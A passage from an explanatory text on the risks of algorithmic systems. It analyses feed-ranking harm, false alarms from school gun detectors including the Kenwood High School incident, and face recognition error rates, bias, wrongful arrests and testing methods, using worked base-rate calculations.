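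Guardrails on single releases can still miss harm that builds up slowly. If a company makes 50 changes a year and each raises late-night use by 0.5 percent, every change stays within the limit, but together they raise it by 28 percent (1.005⁵⁰ ≈ 1.28). The company can measure the total effect by keeping a small, randomly chosen control group on the old version for a year or more and comparing it with everyone else. The comparison may understate the effect, because the control group still sees posts by creators who have adapted to the new ranking.

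In a staged release, a company gives a change to perhaps 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone, and checks the measurements at each step. This catches faults that appear quickly, such as a broken filter or a flood of spam, but is much weaker against rare or slow harm. In the earlier example, each of 100 million users has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of serious harm. A week-long trial on 1 percent of them would produce about 0.02 cases on average, so a week without any cases is almost no evidence that the change is safe. Staging limits how many people a fault reaches, but it does not determine how fast the company can withdraw the change.

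Platforms can act directly on the rabbit hole by limiting repeated content, for example to two videos on a sensitive theme in any ten. But the limit applies only to videos that a classifier recognises as being on that theme. Suppose that without the limit eight of every ten videos in someone's feed would be about despair, and that the classifier recognises 80 percent of those. The system shows two that it recognises and fills the other eight places with videos classified as something else. In the original feed, about 44 percent of the videos classified that way (1.6 of every 3.6) were really about despair, so between three and four of the eight replacements are too. The user still sees between five and six videos about despair in every ten, although the software reports two. Auditors therefore need to label a sample of the feed themselves instead of relying on the platform's labels.

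To test whether such a limit works, a company has to compare users who have it with users who do not, which means withholding a possible protection from some of them. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of TikTok videos related to sadness and suicide. An internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, showed that he had been in a control group of about 10 percent of users who did not receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody can know whether those changes would have prevented his death.

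A company can measure exposure with a control group much smaller than a tenth of its users, which would be 10 million people on a service with 100 million. If the share of users who see long runs of such videos falls from 2 to 1 percent, a test with about 2,300 people in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Showing that the limit prevents deaths would require leaving millions of people unprotected, because deaths are so rare. Medical researchers face the same conflict, and in many trials an independent board can stop the study once the benefit is clear. A platform could adopt that practice, keep children out of the control group, and give everyone the protection as soon as a small test shows that it reduces exposure.

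## Weapon detection: how a false alarm reaches a person

A gun detector's mistake can bring armed police to a harmless person in under half an hour, whereas a feed may take months to harm someone. Several people usually handle the alarm before the police arrive, and each has a chance to stop it.

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells a detector called Gun Detect that searches video from a building's existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. It does not try to identify people, so it avoids the mistaken identities that face recognition can cause. The company says that more than 600 schools have installed it (Matthews 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced it in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024.

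### From a camera frame to a police car

The software searches the cameras' images for people and nearby objects, and estimates the likelihood that an object is a gun. If this estimate reaches a set threshold, the images go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who can dismiss them or forward them to the school. In Baltimore County, the school district's trained safety staff then validate or cancel the alert. They call the police only if they validate it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only "for awareness purposes".

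The table lists what could stop a false alarm at each step, whether or not a particular school does it.

| Step | What can stop a false alarm | What it costs to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Requiring the object to look like a gun in several frames in a row | A second or so, and a gun in view only briefly may go unreported |
| Threshold | A higher minimum score | No time, but more missed guns |
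| Vendor's reviewer | Recognising a harmless object | The time to look at the images, and the reviewers' wages |
| School safety staff | Cancelling the alert | One or two minutes in the Baltimore County case below |
| Police dispatcher | Checking that the alert is still active | A phone call or a look at a screen |
| Officers at the scene | Looking for a gun before drawing their own | More danger to officers and bystanders if the gun is real |

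A two-minute delay to check the images does almost no harm if there is no gun, and may prevent an armed confrontation, but it can lead to deaths if an attacker is about to shoot. During the check, a school can take precautions such as locking the outside doors, which gives some protection against a real attacker and is much easier to reverse than sending armed officers.

Human review removes most of the detector's mistakes. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged in Baltimore County. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 required a call. The district budgets $560,000 a year for the monitoring, or about $5 per student.

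### Why most alarms are false

The base rate explains why so few alerts need the police. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector examines 100,000 objects a day and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000. A real gun comes into view once in two years, and the detector catches such guns 90 percent of the time. Over two years, the expected numbers are:

False alarms: 100,000 × 1/100,000 × 730 days = 730

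Real alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Share of alarms that are real: 0.9 / (730 + 0.9) ≈ 1/812

The detector flags just one harmless object in 100,000, yet only about one alarm in 800 is real. A school that sent police to every alarm without reviewing it first would send armed officers needlessly 811 times for each real gun detected, and would save a couple of minutes in the one real case.

As in content moderation, a lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms, here from phones and umbrellas. The next table keeps the same school and uses invented error rates for three settings:

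| Threshold | Visible guns caught | False positive rate | False alarms in two years | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 7,300 | 1 in 7,450 |
| Middle | 90 percent | 1 in 100,000 | 730 | 1 in 812 |
| High | 60 percent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 73 | 1 in 123 |

Moving from the middle setting to the low one adds 6,570 false alarms and detects 0.08 more guns on average. That is about 82,000 extra false alarms for each extra gun detected.

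Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. Let p be the probability that the gun is real, M the cost of ignoring a real gun and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). Suppose that people judge a missed gun to be 100,000 times as bad as wasting a minute of a reviewer's time, but only 100 times as bad as sending armed police to a harmless child. A reviewer should then look at any object with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being a gun, while the police should come only if the chance is above about one in 100. An alarm with a one in 812 chance of being real deserves a look but not a police car. People will disagree about the ratios, but any reasonable choice gives a much lower threshold for looking at a picture than for sending armed officers.

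A high score from the software does not establish that an object is a gun, because a score that is accurate on test images can be far too high in a school. Suppose half the objects in a test set are guns, and nine out of ten objects that score 90 percent are guns. If guns are a million times rarer in a school and the harmless objects there are similar to those in the test set, only about nine in a million objects with that score will be guns.

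A false positive rate also means little unless its unit is stated. If 7,000 cameras each send one frame a second for eight hours, the software examines about 200 million frames a day. One false alarm per 100,000 frames would then produce about 2,000 false alarms a day. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row removes errors caused by a brief flicker, but it does not help if an object looks like a gun for as long as someone holds it.

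### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a ride home from football practice when Gun Detect raised an alert about one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of Doritos. In November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and two law firms represent them.

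The timeline below separates the school district's account from the allegations the lawsuit adds. Those allegations come from two documents by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the case summary *Omnilert* and *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), and from Simpson's *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

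| Time | The district's account | What the lawsuit alleges |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review | The software gave a 90 percent probability of a gun, and Omnilert's reviewers missed the error |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the police review the alert and cancel it | Officials recognised the mistake within two minutes |
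| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over | The principal sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | At least six police cars and eight officers came. Officers, several with guns drawn, made the four students kneel, handcuffed them and searched them |

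Police body cameras recorded officers approaching with their guns drawn before they handcuffed the students. The officers found no gun. According to the complaint, one officer then said, "It's the Omnilert."

The inspector general's report, published the month after the incident, attributed the software's original error to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, according to The Baltimore Banner. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out a little beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. Omnilert had said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. These accounts are compatible, since a shiny bag held at that angle could resemble a pistol.

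The inspector general also found that the system "did not show any bias", reportedly because the software analyzes objects and not a person's race or gender. That does not rule out bias, because a detector that receives no information about race could still make more mistakes with dark-skinned people, for instance if dark objects are harder to distinguish from dark hands. To find out, investigators would need to compare false alarm rates between groups of students in similar conditions. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question about the principal's decision rather than the software.

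### How a cancelled alert reached the police

The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the safety staff had cancelled the alert. The staff had done their job by catching the detector's mistake, but their decision did not reach everyone who had seen the original alert.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message saying the alert had been cancelled. According to the report, the principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police officers, who said they had cleared the school grounds.

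In STPA terms, the principal's process model was out of date. The principal believed the alert was still active, and calling the police would have been reasonable if it had been. The design made this mistake likely because the cancellation arrived as a separate message and did not replace the alarming picture. A link that showed the word "cancelled" when opened would have corrected the principal's belief when it mattered. A screenshot is even worse because it cannot change after someone sends it.

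The risk also increases with the number of people who receive each alert. Suppose that 15 people receive each of 3,000 alerts that staff later cancel, and that each person has a one in 10,000 chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police. The expected number of mistaken calls is 15 × 3,000 / 10,000, or 4.5. With only three recipients, it would be 0.9. Extra recipients can make a real gun harder to miss, but they do not all need a way to summon police on their own.

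The police already had the information that would have stopped the response, since one of their own facilitators had helped to cancel the alert. But according to the complaint, the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. The alert had also lost its uncertainty by the time the first car arrived, changing from an object for review to a "suspicious person with a weapon". That description gives officers good reason to expect a gun. They can approach differently if they know that software raised the alarm and how often it is wrong. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's related finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

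The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and that school executives and police train twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. The district also said it had provided training before the system started, but investigators could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance records.

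Training helps, but it relies on a worried person remembering the right procedure. The Lawyers' Committee proposes stronger barriers. The dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and nobody could override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agreed. The Committee also wants officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. These measures would have worked at Kenwood despite the principal's mistake. They need an exception for new evidence, though, because a principal who can see a gun through the window should not have to wait for a reviewer.

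The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert apologised to them in a statement quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). The company said the incident "should not have happened", but defended sending anything that could be a gun to trained people, because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It added that the school's safety staff had cancelled the alert in about two minutes and that everyone who had received it was notified.

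The reply is a good defence of a low threshold for human review, but a weaker one of the notification design, because sending a cancellation to the principal's phone did not ensure that the principal saw it. Omnilert's reviewers had also looked at the images and forwarded them. That may have been right if the object was unclear, but this first human check did not stop the alarm.

### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

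Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft and monitored its gauges, some with a computer aid that flagged important events. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable gauges showed that it was wrong.

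Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect, because people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were real. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered fewer alarms when fewer were real. These results can't be applied directly to a system in which one alarm in 800 is real, but the same pattern there would mean ignoring nearly every alarm, including the real one.

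Even a conscientious reviewer can miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in 100 did. If a reviewer of gun alerts also missed 30 percent of the real guns, a detector that caught 90 percent of guns and its reviewer would together catch 63 percent (0.9 × 0.7). The participants had less at stake than a school safety officer, so an officer's miss rate could be lower, but the calculation shows why a vendor's figure for the software alone can overstate the protection a school receives.

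Both problems can arise in the same school district because different people see different numbers of alerts. Staff in Baltimore County have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If the total were 3,000, spread evenly across schools, each principal would have seen about 18, while the central safety office would have seen them all. The central staff would be more prone to fatigue. The principals would have little experience of how harmless objects look in an alert, and might find a picture marked as a possible gun very persuasive.

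It is unclear whether automation bias caused the call at Kenwood. The principal watched the video and tried to reach the safety staff rather than simply trusting the alert, and an overlooked text message could by itself explain the mistake. Still, the principal reported a threat after looking at the same images that the safety staff had dismissed.

Airports make screeners less likely to miss rare weapons by inserting artificial images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they check. A gun detection company could do the same with its reviewers, which would keep them in practice and measure how many guns they miss. The software would have to remove each test image before it could reach a school or the police. Reviewers could also record their judgement before seeing the software's score, so that a score such as 90 percent did not influence them.

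### Wi-Fi sensing at Hempfield

Cameras cannot detect a gun inside a bag. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried Wi-AI, a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed weapons. It was developed by CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the radio waves around them, and software searches for patterns associated with weapons.

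Wi-AI often confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the school switched it off, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system. Superintendent Mark Holtzman said it was "not near 95%". Skip Smith, chief executive of CurvePoint, said site conditions had affected reliability and described Hempfield as a test site, not an operational deployment. The district will get its money back and is open to testing the technology again. It continues to use walk-through detectors.

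Reaching the target might not have been enough. If 2,000 people enter a school each day and the system wrongly flags 5 percent, staff must deal with 100 false alarms a day.

Radio sensing also makes an alarm harder to check. A reviewer can see a bag of chips in a camera image, but can't easily recognise one from a pattern in radio waves. Someone may have to stop the student and search the bag instead, so a false alarm reaches a person sooner. The trial did work as a safeguard in one respect, because the school discovered the problem before making the detector its main defence.

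### Evidence that detectors find real guns

Detailed public accounts of these systems catching real guns are much harder to find than accounts of false alarms. After the Kenwood incident, the Baltimore County councilman Julian Jones said that the school district and the police had shared examples in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes". The district's statement gives no details of the examples, including whether any involved a gun. The inspector general's figures do not show how many real guns were detected, because an alert can justify a call to the police without involving a real firearm. Some of the other alerts were about replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the figures also do not show that all of those alerts were plain mistakes, as the lawsuit's figure of more than 99 percent false positives suggests.

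A lawsuit also alleges that Omnilert's system missed a real gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville. In May 2026 an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The complaint alleges that Gun Detect was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. No court has established these claims.

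A few real incidents cannot establish a detection rate. A system that caught two guns out of two could have a true rate as low as 22 percent, because a detector with that rate would catch both about 5 percent of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Companies can run many more trials with replica guns. These trials have to include poor light, long distances and guns only partly in view, because a detector that works on a pistol held up in a bright corridor may miss one that a student holds low against a dark coat. Regulators have begun to challenge vendors whose claims go beyond their evidence.

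## Face recognition: false matches and deliberate evasion

Unlike a gun detector, which detects a type of object, a face recognition system identifies a particular person. A false match can give the police an innocent person's name, and they may arrest that person months later and miles from the camera.

### From a photograph to a decision

Face recognition software first finds the face in an image and straightens it. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred. Developers train the network on photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people do not.

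Many systems compare two vectors, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, and two vectors that point the same way score 1. Suppose each vector has only three numbers and the stored photograph gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new photograph of the same person that gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.96, while a stranger's photograph that gives (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48.

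The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The owner sets that threshold as a matter of policy, as Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition*, a talk from NIST, the US standards institute. As with gun detectors, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more misses. Each developer uses its own scale, so a threshold of 0.6 in one product can't be compared with one of 55 in another.

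Verification checks whether someone is the person they claim to be, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. Identification determines who in a list the person is, if anyone, and police use it to search for suspects. Verification needs one comparison, but identification may need millions, so a false match is more likely. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger's face will unlock someone's phone at about one in a million, and higher for twins, siblings and young children. That rate is low for a phone but would be far too high for searching a national police database.

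### How false matches grow with the list

Let f be the probability that two different people match, and N the number of faces on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that a person who is not on the list matches at least one face is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the false match rate is one in a million per comparison, a search against a list of 100,000 faces has about a 9.5 percent chance of producing at least one false match. With a million faces, the chance is 63 percent. British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, so at the same rate each search would produce about 19 false matches on average.

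When the result is small, it is close to f × N, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false matches. The UK's National Physical Laboratory relies on this rule in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of software for scanning crowds. From a trial with 180,000 faces on the list, it estimated that a list of 18,000 would produce a false alert for one passer-by in 5,700, and a list of 1,800 for one in 57,000. If 35,000 people walk past in a day, that means about six false alerts with the list of 18,000 and probably one or none with the list of 1,800.

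The comparisons in a search are not quite independent, because they all use the same photograph and some faces resemble many others. Suppose that a tenth of people have ten times the average chance of a false match and everyone else has none. With 100,000 faces on the list, 6.3 percent of people would get a false match, rather than the 9.5 percent calculated by assuming independence, but for that tenth the chance would be 63 percent. In the laboratory's trial, all seven false alerts at the main threshold came from three of the 401 volunteers. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* adds that some search software does not make N separate comparisons, so the formula does not apply to it and the whole search has to be tested.

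### Why a large search always finds somebody

Investigators often search without a similarity threshold. The software then ranks the whole database by similarity and returns the top candidates for a person to review, even if the suspect isn't in the database and every candidate is wrong.

A bigger database also makes the wrong candidates more convincing. NIST (2019) found that larger collections tend to produce higher scores because they contain more similar people. The reviewer then has to tell the suspect apart from the closest lookalike among millions, which is much harder than comparing two people at random. People are not very good even at ordinary face matching. Policing Insight cites error rates of up to 32.5 and 34 percent on two standard tests. It uses these figures to defend the software, but they also weaken the case for relying on human review.

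In a *Joint assurance review* by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, only 81 of 4,006 searches of two UK databases produced a positive match or lead. Some of the others may have failed because the photograph was poor, but the people checking the results spend most of their time on lists from which they should choose nobody.

### What recent tests found

The best software is now extremely accurate on good photographs. In NIST's test on 12 million police mugshots, the leading algorithm missed 0.12 percent of the people who were in the database and returned false matches in 0.3 percent of searches for people who were not, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by the vendor Neurotechnology. If the comparisons were independent, the false match rate would be about one in 4 billion for each pair of faces.

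The National Physical Laboratory has also tested two algorithms for searching stored photographs. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software in the Police National Database, and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the algorithm planned to replace that software. Both tests used sharp photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

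| Software and images | Faces on the list | Threshold | Listed people found | False match for an unlisted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsight, live video on bright days | 18,000 | 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 (estimated) |
| Corsight, same video | 18,000 | 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 (estimated) |
| Cognitec, good photographs | 180,000 | 0.9 | 91.9% | None seen |
| Cognitec, same photographs | 180,000 | 0.8 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
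| Cognitec, same photographs | 180,000 | 0.7 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| Idemia, same photographs | 180,000 | 3,500 | 100% | None seen |

According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test, the setting police use finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. In the test, rates that high occurred only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where false matches were also common.

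Idemia's software made no false matches in 3,914 searches of a list of 180,000 faces, but a test of that size cannot rule out a true rate of about 0.08 percent. On a database of 19 million faces, that rate could rise to about 8 percent. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, and NIST's results suggest that good software can do far better. Still, the test does not settle how the system will perform nationally.

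Image quality affects accuracy as much as the algorithm does. Poor photographs often cause misses, and Grother shows that they can also cause false matches, because very small images of two different people may get a high score. The police inspectorate for England and Wales found users submitting blurred images and images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The tests on sharp photographs are a poor guide to the accuracy of such searches.

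### Demographic differences

A single threshold can give very different error rates for different groups. Grother reports that one verification algorithm, tested on men aged 20 to 35, falsely matched pairs of men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550. If someone used that threshold to search a list of 1,000 men from the same country as the man in the photograph, the formula would give a false match in about 4 percent of searches for the Polish men and 48 percent for the Ghanaian men.

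The Cognitec test found a similar problem. At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. Black women had a rate of 9.9 percent and Black men only 0.4 percent, so a comparison by ethnicity alone would have hidden much of the difference. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way.

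In a search of stored photographs, the people at risk from a false match are those in the database who resemble the person in the submitted picture, and most of them belong to the same demographic group as that person. In a live deployment, the risk falls on the person walking past, whom officers stop.

According to NIST, poor photography causes many misses, for example when a camera under-exposes dark skin, and better lighting can reduce them. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. A higher threshold or a better-trained model may fix this, but better cameras will not.

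The laboratory calls Corsight's software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three people had false alerts at that setting, too few to detect any but a very large difference. At a threshold of 50, with a list of 18,000, the estimated false alert rate was about one in 375 for Black women, compared with one in 1,900 overall, and the laboratory judged the software not equitable. Police guidance suggests keeping the rate below one in 1,000.

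The Home Office has bought the Idemia software partly in response to the Cognitec findings, and police have reissued their guidance on checking results by eye. The data protection regulator learned of the bias only shortly before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The database was running an old version of Cognitec's product, and the company told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced the bias.

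### The arrest of Robert Williams

Kashmir Hill documented the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb, in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), a *New York Times* article. In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The following March, an examiner with the Michigan State Police searched 49 million photographs for a match to a still from the shop's security video. The results included Williams's driving licence photograph.

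The examiner sent the result to Detroit police in a report marked, in capital letters, as neither a positive identification nor probable cause for arrest. A detective then put Williams's picture in a line-up of six photographs and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, picked Williams.

Police arrested him in January 2020 on his front lawn, in front of his wife and daughters. When detectives questioned him the next day, he held the picture of the thief beside his face, and they could see that the two did not match. They still kept him in custody until that evening, about 30 hours after his arrest. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

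Corroboration failed as a safeguard because the line-up mostly repeated the search. The line-up seemed to satisfy the report's instruction that detectives find other evidence. But the software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then looked for the person who most resembled that man.

Such a line-up adds little evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that the software's candidate is the thief, and that the contractor would pick the real thief 80 percent of the time. If she would also pick an innocent lookalike 60 percent of the time, her choice raises the chance of guilt only to 13 percent. Now suppose the suspect had the same 10 percent chance of guilt but came from an unrelated tip, and looked no more like the thief than the other five people did. She would then pick an innocent suspect about one time in six, and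 her choice would raise the chance of guilt to 35 percent.

At about the time of the theft, Williams had posted a video online that could have supported an alibi, but nobody asked where he had been. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone solely on a face recognition result or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made the same mistake, and their treatment of candidate matches as probable cause instead of leads resulted in wrongful arrests (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*). In November 2026 the inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence and not evidence. A printed warning did not protect Williams. A stronger safeguard would be to require anyone requesting an arrest warrant to first record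 at least one piece of evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance.

### Live use in the street

Live face recognition systems compare passers-by on camera with a watchlist and alert nearby officers to possible matches. Western Australia's police finished a five-month trial of the technology on 31 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) gives most of the figures, and Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) adds the number of alerts.

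| Western Australia trial | |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 100, at 43 locations |
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 9 |
| Arrests | 122 |

The police calculated an error rate of 0.00065 percent by dividing nine incorrect alerts by all the scans. Dividing by the 292 alerts instead gives 3.08 percent. Both figures are correct, but a passer-by who wants to know the chance of a mistaken stop needs the rate per scan, while an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the rate per alert.

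About 97 percent of the alerts were correct, a far higher share than for the gun detectors, partly because people on the list walked past fairly often. The system gave roughly one correct alert per 4,900 scans and one false alert per 153,000. The share of correct alerts would fall if police filled the list with people unlikely to pass the camera, because a longer list produces more false alerts even if the people on it never appear.

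The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest or complaint, though each led to an interaction with an officer. Police also located ten people for welfare checks, and said the system immediately deleted images of people not on the list. In Britain, the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes live deployments as targeted, limited in time and place, and announced with signs.

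Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate and objects that they scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever". The Lead's *Facial recognition technology* reports that Silkie Carlo of the British group Big Brother Watch warned of an "open prison". In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) writes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considers police face recognition too dangerous even if it is fully accurate.

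The trial supports the police on accuracy. It does not resolve the objection to scanning more than a million people to make 122 arrests, which concerns what the state may do to people it does not suspect and would still apply if the error rate were lower. Accuracy in one trial also does not carry over to every force. Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

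### When someone wants the system to fail

All these error rates are for people who are not trying to fool the software. An attacker looks for the conditions in which it fails and then recreates them. A building's owner may accept the risk that one impostor in 1,000 gets past a door by luck, but an attacker who discovers why that attempt succeeded may succeed every time afterwards, and can tell others how. A second camera running the same software adds little protection, because whatever fools one will probably fool both.

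Even without such a discovery, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Limiting the number of attempts is therefore a simple and useful defence.

Grother divides attacks on the camera into spoofing, where someone tries to match another person, and evasion, where someone tries not to match their own stored photograph. Spoofing is a particular problem for faces because photographs of most people are easy to find online, and people cannot change their face after a leak as they would a password.

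Spoof detection checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. Depending on the product, it may measure depth, examine how light reflects from the skin or ask the user to respond to a prompt. The system also has to confirm that the images come from a trusted camera, because an attacker might feed in a false video signal instead. Testers measure spoof detection with two error rates:

Attack error rate (APCER) = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks of that type

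Genuine-user error rate (BPCER) = genuine users rejected as attacks / all genuine users

The words "of that type" are important. Suppose testers try three types of attack 1,000 times each, and the detector wrongly accepts none of the first, 10 of the second and 400 of the third. The pooled error rate is about 14 percent, but an attacker who knows the results will use the third type and succeed 40 percent of the time. The highest rate is therefore the one that matters, and it doesn't measure how well the detector handles types of attack that nobody has tested.

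A stricter detector also rejects more genuine users. If an airport gate wrongly rejected 2 percent of 10,000 genuine travellers a day, staff would have to check 200 people. Checking by staff is a tolerable fallback if there are enough of them and they do not treat a rejection as proof of fraud.

An attack can also begin with the passport photograph. A morph is a single image blended from photographs of two people, and if it gets into a passport, both may be able to use the document. Grother explains that software trained to detect morphs made by one program often fails on those made by another it has not seen. This is another case of distribution shift, and an adversary can cause it deliberately. Comparing the passport photograph with a live picture of the traveller generalises better, and passport offices can remove much of the hazard by taking the photographs themselves.

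Evasion is harder to measure than false matches because it raises no alarm. The Western Australian figures do not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. The National Physical Laboratory's 89 percent does not measure evasion either, because its volunteers were not trying to avoid recognition. A police force could get a better estimate by secretly adding volunteers to the watchlist during a deployment and asking some of them to try to avoid recognition.

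## Testing and approval of security devices

There are three main ways to test a security device. Testers can run its software on stored data (a technology evaluation), stage events with actors and objects (a scenario evaluation), or measure the device in normal operation (an operational evaluation). These terms are used in ISO/IEC 19795, the international series of standards for testing biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical features. Adding volunteers to a live watchlist combines the last two methods. The same three types of evaluation also work for gun detectors.

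| Test | Question it answers | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | How well does the algorithm tell targets from everything else? | The site's own cameras, lighting and crowds, and everyone who acts on an alert |
| Staged, with actors and objects | Do the camera and software together detect known targets in chosen conditions? | The variety of harmless objects on an ordinary day, and usually the guards and police |
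| Normal operation | How many alerts does this site get, and how many are false? | Most missed targets, and events too rare to happen during the trial |

Stored data allow the fairest comparison between products, because every product gets the same images. NIST's error figures for face recognition come from tests on stored images. In a staged test, an actor might carry a replica pistol past a school's own cameras. The testers know when it was in view, so they can count the misses. But they can't reproduce all the umbrellas, lunchboxes and other harmless objects the cameras would see in a year, so only a trial in normal operation gives a realistic false alarm rate. Such a trial will probably involve no real guns, so it can't measure the detection rate. A school therefore needs both a staged test and a trial, with the device on the same setting in each.

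Any of these tests can end when the alert appears on a screen, in which case it doesn't measure how people respond. At Kenwood High School, an evaluator who stopped watching when the safety staff cancelled the alert would have recorded one false alarm, corrected within two minutes, and missed the arrival of the police 17 minutes later.

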